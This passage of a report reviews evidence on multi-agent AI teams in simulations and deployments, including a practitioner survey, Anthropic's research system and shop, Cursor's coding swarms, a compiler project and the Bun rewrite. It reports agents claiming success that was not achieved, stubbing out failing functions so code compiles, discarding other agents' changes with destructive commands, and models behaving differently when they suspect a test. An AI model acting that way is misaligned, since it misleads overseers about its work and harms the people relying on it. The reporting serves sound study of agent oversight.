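Simulations can also make agents look worse than they would be in production, because researchers often choose cases in which they expect failures. Williams and colleagues compared their forecasts, which were based on ordinary conversations, with forecasts based on difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. For kinds of misbehaviour whose real rate changed by at least half, the forecasts from ordinary conversations got the direction of change right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for those from difficult prompts. Difficult prompts can reveal what might go wrong, but in this comparison they were a poor guide to how often it would.

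In several experiments on agent teams, researchers set up the problems that the agents faced. They chose coding requests that were bound to conflict, or wrote handoffs that put a deadline before a missing approval. Such results may not hold in real use. In one study, compaction summaries lost most of the instructions that researchers had planted in long histories, but in another they kept most of the constraints that people had given coding agents in real sessions. The two studies used different models and methods, so the artificial setting may explain only part of the difference.

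A simulation may also leave out things that would prevent or correct a team's errors. The conversations that showed semantic collapse had no task and no new information, whereas a purchasing team receives current prices, invoices and questions from staff. A supplier can call to ask about a strange order. Operators can also restrict what agents may do, so an error in a message need not result in a purchase.

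Models sometimes recognise that they are being tested, which could bias the results in either direction. A model might follow rules more carefully because it suspects someone is watching, or take a forbidden action because it assumes the situation isn't real. Williams and colleagues found that replies to real conversations showed about as much of this awareness as replies in production traffic, and far less than replies in traditional tests.

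These objections apply more to estimates of how often failures occur than to evidence that failures are possible. They also depend on the safeguards being present and working. For example, in about two in five of the LangGraph systems that pause for a person's input, a restart before the person answers would erase the paused run.

Developers can measure what a safeguard contributes by running the same tasks with and without it. For example, a purchasing team could process a hundred past orders in a sandbox, first with software that blocks unapproved purchases and then with only the written rule. If unapproved orders appeared only in the second test, the company would know it was relying on the software to enforce the rule.

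## What deployed systems show

Software that blocks unapproved orders takes one decision away from the agents, but companies that use agents for real work often restrict them much further. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with the teams behind 20 deployed systems and a survey of 306 people who build agents, conducted between April and November 2025. Its main survey results cover the 86 respondents whose systems had reached production or a pilot.

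### How companies restrict their agents

All the survey questions were optional, so the number of answers varies.

| Practice | Share of systems | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| At most ten steps before a person intervenes | 68% | 60 |
| Fewer than five steps before a person intervenes | 47% | 60 |
| People check the output | 74% | 31 |
| A model judge checks the output | 52% | 31 |
| The main users are people, not other software | 92.5% | 67 |
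| The system uses more than one model | 59% | 22 |

With 60 answers, the true share behind the 68% could plausibly be between 56% and 80%. The 74% counts every system in which people check the output at all, because respondents could choose several evaluation methods, and 39% used both people and a model judge. Pan and colleagues nevertheless describe these systems as depending mainly on human evaluation.

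Of the 20 systems covered in the interviews, 16 followed a fixed workflow. For example, one system prepares requests for insurance approval by looking up the patient's coverage, reviewing whether the treatment is medically necessary and then identifying risks. The agent decides how to carry out each step but not which steps to take. Only one team let its agent explore freely. That agent worked in a sandbox, and automated tests checked its changes before they reached production.

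Other teams restrict what an agent can do. An agent that investigates software incidents can read the production system but not change it, so it writes a bug report for an engineer. Another agent has only the permissions of the person using it.

Some teams also keep old models running next to new ones, because developers tune their prompts and tests to one model's behaviour and an upgrade can break the workflow. This supports the earlier inference that a new model version can disturb a working system, though Pan and colleagues cite only one case and do not report how the workflow broke.

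### What the restrictions contain and what they give up

Developers told Pan and colleagues that they chose these restrictions for reliability, and the experiments on opacity, waste and drift suggest how a limit on steps could help. However, Pan and colleagues did not compare failure rates with and without the restrictions.

The effect on token use is the easiest to calculate. In the earlier example of a shared conversation, the agents would read a total of 32,500 tokens over ten messages and 2,575,000 over 100, about 79 times as many. A limit of ten steps also ends any run that would otherwise never stop.

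A person who reviews a run after ten steps has a short record to read. In the unapproved pump order, the third worker submitted the order at step 11, so a reviewer could have asked after step 10 whether 9,600 euros included delivery and tax. But this review would have come in time only because the order took more than ten steps. A rule that a person must approve every purchase would apply however many steps the order took.

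The same review can stop semantic drift if the reviewer compares the work with the original request. A reviewer who reads only the latest message could accept "keep orders under 10,000 euros where possible" as easily as an agent would.

In return, companies give up the flexibility that makes agent teams attractive for open-ended work. A 200-step task with a review after every ten steps would interrupt someone 19 times before it finished, and reviewers interrupted that often may stop reading carefully.

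Inefficiency seems to matter less to these companies than it does in the research. Interviewed teams said that running a model costs little compared with paying the experts it supports, such as doctors and senior engineers. Two-thirds of the surveyed systems could take minutes or longer to respond. A company with these priorities has little reason to risk using an unpredictable team of agents to save time.

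The sample favours teams that succeeded, because abandoned projects could not count as deployed. Some abandoned projects may have used a ten-step limit too, so the survey does not show that such limits cause success. Pan and colleagues also recruited through their own professional networks, and some companies did not let their staff give interviews. The researchers present the results as evidence of how developers approach deployment, not as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

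The survey also provides little information about how agents interact. A system that uses several models does not necessarily have several agents, and only about 8% of the systems mainly served other software. The best evidence on agent teams with more freedom comes from companies' descriptions of their own systems.

### Freedom and its limits in Anthropic's research system

In Claude's research feature, the lead agent decides how many workers to create and what each should do. Anthropic reports that in early versions, lead agents created 50 workers for simple questions, and agents searched endlessly for sources that did not exist and distracted one another with constant updates. Vague instructions, such as one about the semiconductor shortage, led workers to repeat each other's searches.

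The developers added rules about effort to the prompts. A simple factual question now gets one agent and 3 to 10 tool calls. A direct comparison gets two to four workers with 10 to 15 calls each, and complex research may use more than ten workers. These rules are written guidance, so a lead agent can still misjudge a question or ignore them. Anthropic says they help prevent excessive effort, but gives no figures for how often the problem occurred before or after the change.

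Anthropic's account, published in June 2025, mixes measurements with the company's explanations of them.

| Reported result | Anthropic's explanation | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| A team scored 90.2% higher than a single agent on an internal research test | Separate context windows let the team spend enough tokens on the question | Whether a single agent with the same budget would close the gap |
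| Token use accounted for 80% of the variation in scores on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online | More tokens help agents solve the problem | Whether the extra tokens caused the better scores |
| Working in parallel cut research time by up to 90% on complex questions | Workers search at the same time and use several tools at once | The average saving |
| Later agents finished 40% faster after an agent had rewritten a faulty tool's description | The new description helped them avoid mistakes | The saving for tools that already have good descriptions |

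The company also found that a single agent typically uses about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and a team about 15 times as many, so a team uses about 3.75 times as many as a single agent. If that ratio held on the internal test, where the team scored 1.9 times as high as the single agent, the team used about twice as many tokens per point. This estimate is rough because the token figures come from general use.

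The account also describes a problem with opacity. Users complained that the agents missed obvious information, but the developers could not tell whether the agents had searched badly, chosen poor sources or run into a broken tool. Full tracing let them find the causes. In normal operation, Anthropic monitors the pattern of decisions and interactions without reading individual conversations, to protect users' privacy. This monitoring should reveal a lead agent that creates 50 workers. It would probably miss an agent passing on a rule as a suggestion, because the message would still pass between the same two agents at the same stage.

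People found some failures only by reading the answers. Testers noticed that early agents tended to choose websites designed to rank highly in search results rather than more authoritative sources such as academic papers. The developers added guidance on source quality, which helped.

Agents may be in the middle of a task when developers release a new version, so Anthropic runs the old and new versions side by side and gradually moves traffic to the new one. This protects running tasks, but two similar requests on the same day may go to different versions. Anyone investigating a failure therefore needs a trace that records which version handled the request.

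### What happened when Cursor let agents organise themselves

Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, has tried much larger teams. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Lin, January 2026) describes its attempts to have agents build a web browser. At first, all the agents had equal status and chose their own tasks from a shared file. An agent had to lock the file before changing it, so that two agents could not claim the same task.

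Agents held the lock for too long, failed to release it or changed the file without it. Twenty agents got about as much done as two or three, because they spent most of their time waiting for the lock. When Lin replaced the locks with a system that rejected outdated changes, the agents avoided difficult tasks and kept making small, safe edits, and none took responsibility for making the whole browser work.

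The design that worked removed much of the agents' freedom. Lin's follow-up, *Towards self-driving codebases*, describes planners that divide the work and workers that carry it out. Workers do not message each other. Each one works on its own copy of the code, then sends the planner that set the task a single handoff, which includes any concerns and departures from the plan.

With this design, hundreds of agents ran for about a week without help, making 10 million tool calls and writing over a million lines of code. The browser they built was a research project and fell well short of a finished product.

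Lin's team logged every message, action and command output so that it could replay a session, and used AI to search the logs. Serious problems were easy to find because many agents had them at once. For example, many agents ran the same command to undo changes. A rare mistake by one agent would be much harder to spot among 10 million tool calls.

A vague instruction did more damage than it would have with one agent. When told to implement the specifications for web browsers, many agents worked on features that few websites use. Lin also reports that agents lost focus over long runs, a problem he calls drift. The team told them to rewrite their notes instead of adding to them, and periodically started again with fresh agents. Lin did not measure whether the meaning of particular instructions or terms changed.

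Checking everything immediately was also wasteful. When the system required perfect code before every change, one small error could stop all work while many agents tried to fix it and got in each other's way. Lin's team chose to tolerate a small, steady number of errors and correct them before release. That is reasonable for code nobody is using yet, but a purchasing team cannot place an unapproved order and correct it later.

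### How activity can hide waste

Lin's later experiment, described in *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (July 2026), gives the most detailed figures on waste. It compared how an older and a newer version of Cursor's system rebuilt the database program SQLite from its 835-page manual, without internet access or the original code. The table shows the runs that used Grok 4.5 for every role. A commit is a saved change to the code, and a merge conflict occurs when two changes do not fit together.

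| Measure | Older system | Newer system |
|---|---|---|
| Time covered | About 2 hours, then stopped | 4 hours |
| Commits | 68,000 | About one-seventieth as many per hour |
| Merge conflicts | Over 70,000 | Fewer than 1,000 |
| Conflicts in the most contested file | 7,771 | 47 |
| Separate packages of code | 54 | 9 |

The older system produced more commits, but it had more than one conflict per commit. Its packages also included three separate versions of the component for handling database queries, because planners that had no information about each other had built it in different ways.

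Test scores could also mask waste. With Claude Fable 5 as planner and Cursor's Composer 2.5 as worker, both systems eventually passed all the hidden tests, but the older one needed 64,305 lines of code and the newer one 9,908.

Cursor changed several things between the two versions. In the newer system, planners make design decisions themselves and record them in shared documents. Code that relies on a decision must link to the document, and software checks the link. If two planners contradict each other, another agent reconciles their documents. This step resembles a test of whether agents mean the same thing by a term, except that it compares written decisions instead of answers to examples. Agents can also flag a file that has grown too large, and the system then blocks changes to it until another agent splits it.

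The newer system also uses a neutral agent to settle merge conflicts. In January, Lin had written of the earlier version that workers could handle conflicts themselves and that a central agent only caused delays. By July, he had found that workers tended to overwrite the other agent's change or abandon their own. Cursor made all the changes at once, so the experiment does not show which one saved the most work.

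The new system's runs cost from $1,339, with Claude Opus 4.8 as planner and Composer 2.5 as worker, to $10,565, with GPT-5.5 in both roles. Workers accounted for $411 of the lower cost and $9,373 of the higher. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* attributes this gap almost entirely to the price of the worker model, but its figures suggest that token use also contributed. The cheaper run used 2.6 billion tokens in total and the GPT-5.5 run used 14.7 billion. The GPT-5.5 run therefore used 5.7 times as many tokens and cost 7.9 times as much.

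Newer models do not necessarily avoid runaway activity. Lin had planned to use GPT-5.6 Sol but left it out because its spirals were worse than any other model's and there was no time to adjust its prompts. The published results therefore exclude the worst spirals. Cursor also has a commercial interest in agent teams, and it did not test whether a single agent could do the same work with an equal budget.

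### A compiler built without a lead agent

Anthropic ran a smaller team of agents with even less central control. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes using 16 agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 to write a compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions a computer can run. The project took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, and cost just under $20,000. The agents had no leader and could communicate only through the files they shared.

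These agents also used locks, but each lock covered one task rather than the whole list. An agent that found a task taken could choose another instead of waiting. This worked well while the compiler was failing hundreds of separate tests, because each agent could fix a different one.

Working in parallel stopped helping when the agents tried to compile Linux, which was effectively one large task. All 16 ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini solved this by compiling most of Linux with an existing compiler and only a random selection of files with the agents' compiler, so agents could find different bugs in different files. This made the parts of the task independent, which fits the finding of Kim and colleagues that teams do best when the parts are separate.

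The finished compiler could build Linux and passed 99% of the tests in most test suites, but new features often broke old ones and the code it produced was slow. It also relied on the existing compiler for one stage of booting Linux. Carlini warns that people can easily see tests pass and wrongly assume the job is finished.

### A multi-agent rewrite that reached production

The strongest evidence that a large team of agents can produce usable software comes from Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how about 64 Claude agents at a time translated Bun into Rust in 11 days, at a cost of about $165,000. Sumner estimates that three engineers would have needed a year, though he works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and sells Claude.

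Sumner largely determined how the agents coordinated. He built about 50 workflows in which one agent wrote code, two others reviewed it for mistakes and another applied the corrections. The reviewers saw the changed code but not the writer's reasoning, so a persuasive explanation could not influence them. Sumner spent most of the 11 days reading the results and adjusting the workflows.

Even so, agents interfered with each other within minutes. One set aside unfinished work in a folder it shared with others, another restored it, and then an agent ran a command that discarded uncommitted changes. Sumner stopped the run and prohibited those commands.

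The agents also misread Sumner's instruction to get all the packages to compile, and replaced functions that caused errors with empty ones. The code then compiled but did not work. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the problem disappeared within hours.

Another error resembles a requirement getting lost between stages. An agent set a limit to 64 as a placeholder and noted that a later phase should supply the real value, but no later phase did. The mistake cut the number of file names that Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and some real projects exceeded that number. The note was readable and accurate, but nothing forced a later agent to act on it.

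Sumner's figures also show how much agents reread. They read about 78 billion tokens and wrote 690 million, a ratio of 113 to 1. About 92% of the tokens they read came from a cache, which made the bill far lower.

Claude Code has used the new version of Bun since June 2026. Sumner reports that the rewrite broke 19 things that are known to have worked before, and that the team has fixed them all. But the agents had advantages that most business teams lack. The original program showed exactly what the new one should do, and existing tests made over a million checks on some platforms. The pump-buying agents had no comparable way to test whether they had interpreted "confirmed" as their company intended.

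### Agents in a shop and a social network

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) comes closer to ordinary business. For several months, three Claude agents ran a small shop that sold snacks and merchandise in the company's offices. One was the shopkeeper, another acted as chief executive, and a third designed and ordered clothing and other merchandise. The shopkeeper could research suppliers but not pay them, so a person had to check every purchase.

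Anthropic added the chief executive partly to stop the shopkeeper from giving too many discounts. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both cost the shop the full price of the sale. The chief executive turned down more than 100 requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many. Anthropic suspects that the shop became profitable despite the chief executive. The two agents ran on the same model and shared many weaknesses, which may also explain why supervisors did little to improve the debates that Pitre and colleagues studied.

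The agents sometimes talked to each other all night. One exchange lasted nearly 13 hours, according to the chief executive, and turned into mutual congratulation about "eternal transcendence". This resembles the narrowing conversations that Kong and colleagues produced in the laboratory, but it happened in a team with real work to do. Firmer instructions eventually stopped it.

In another case, the shopkeeper confused naming the chief executive with electing one. Staff were choosing the name when one employee claimed, without evidence, that a large group had voted for one name. The shopkeeper then announced that a member of staff had become the actual chief executive. Employees were deliberately testing the system, so the case does not show how often such confusion would arise between agents left alone.

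Clear roles and procedures worked better than supervision. The merchandise agent succeeded partly because its job did not overlap with the shopkeeper's. Requiring the shopkeeper to research prices and delivery times before making an offer also led to more realistic promises.

Agents can also wrongly report that their work is complete. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks interacting with agents that had email, chat accounts and access to a computer. They documented uncontrolled use of resources and several cases in which an agent reported success when the state of the system showed otherwise. The researchers were trying to expose weaknesses, so their 11 case studies show that these failures can happen but not how often they do.

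Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, provides evidence about shared conventions in a large, open population. According to *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026), it has over two million registered agents, which post, comment and vote without human participants. In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) followed 148,000 agents for a month and found that they adopted the norms of particular communities and enforced them elsewhere. Agents that moved between companies might carry over conventions in the same way. But Moltbook agents do not share a task, so the finding does not show whether such conventions make teams misunderstand their work.

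### Which failures from tests also occurred in the field

The main projects differed greatly in size and in how much the agents decided for themselves.

| Project | Agents | Duration | Cost | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web browser | Hundreds | About a week | Trillions of tokens | Working research prototype |
| C compiler | 16 | Two weeks | Just under $20,000 | Could build Linux, with limitations |
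| Bun | About 64 at a time | 11 days | About $165,000 | In production, with 19 known regressions fixed |
| Shop | 3 | Several months | Not published | Mostly profitable by the end |

The clearest field evidence is of waste. Agents duplicated work in Anthropic's research system, both of Cursor's projects and the compiler project. In several of the coding projects, they overwrote each other's changes, much as they did when Mediratta and colleagues gave them conflicting requests. Some runs in research, coding and the shop continued without useful progress.

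Opacity also appeared, but it was harder to measure. Until it added tracing, Anthropic could not explain why its research agents missed information, and both Cursor and *Agents of Chaos* report agents that wrongly claimed to have finished. None of the operators reports how many failures it could not explain, or how often its first diagnosis was wrong. These accounts therefore cannot show whether failure attribution is as inaccurate in deployed systems as it is on benchmarks.

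The evidence for semantic drift is weaker still. Agents misread instructions in the research system and the Bun rewrite, and the shopkeeper confused naming an executive with appointing one, but these were mostly sudden misunderstandings. No account tracks whether an instruction weakens over a series of handoffs, or traces a broken rule to compaction. None describes agents developing a code people could not read or exchanging internal states instead of text.

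That absence is not strong evidence that these failures are rare in production. Version-control software counts merge conflicts automatically, and a provider's bill shows how many tokens a team used, but there is no such count for weakened rules. If a purchasing agent loses the rule that a person must approve orders above 10,000 euros, every record will look normal in a month when no order exceeds that amount.
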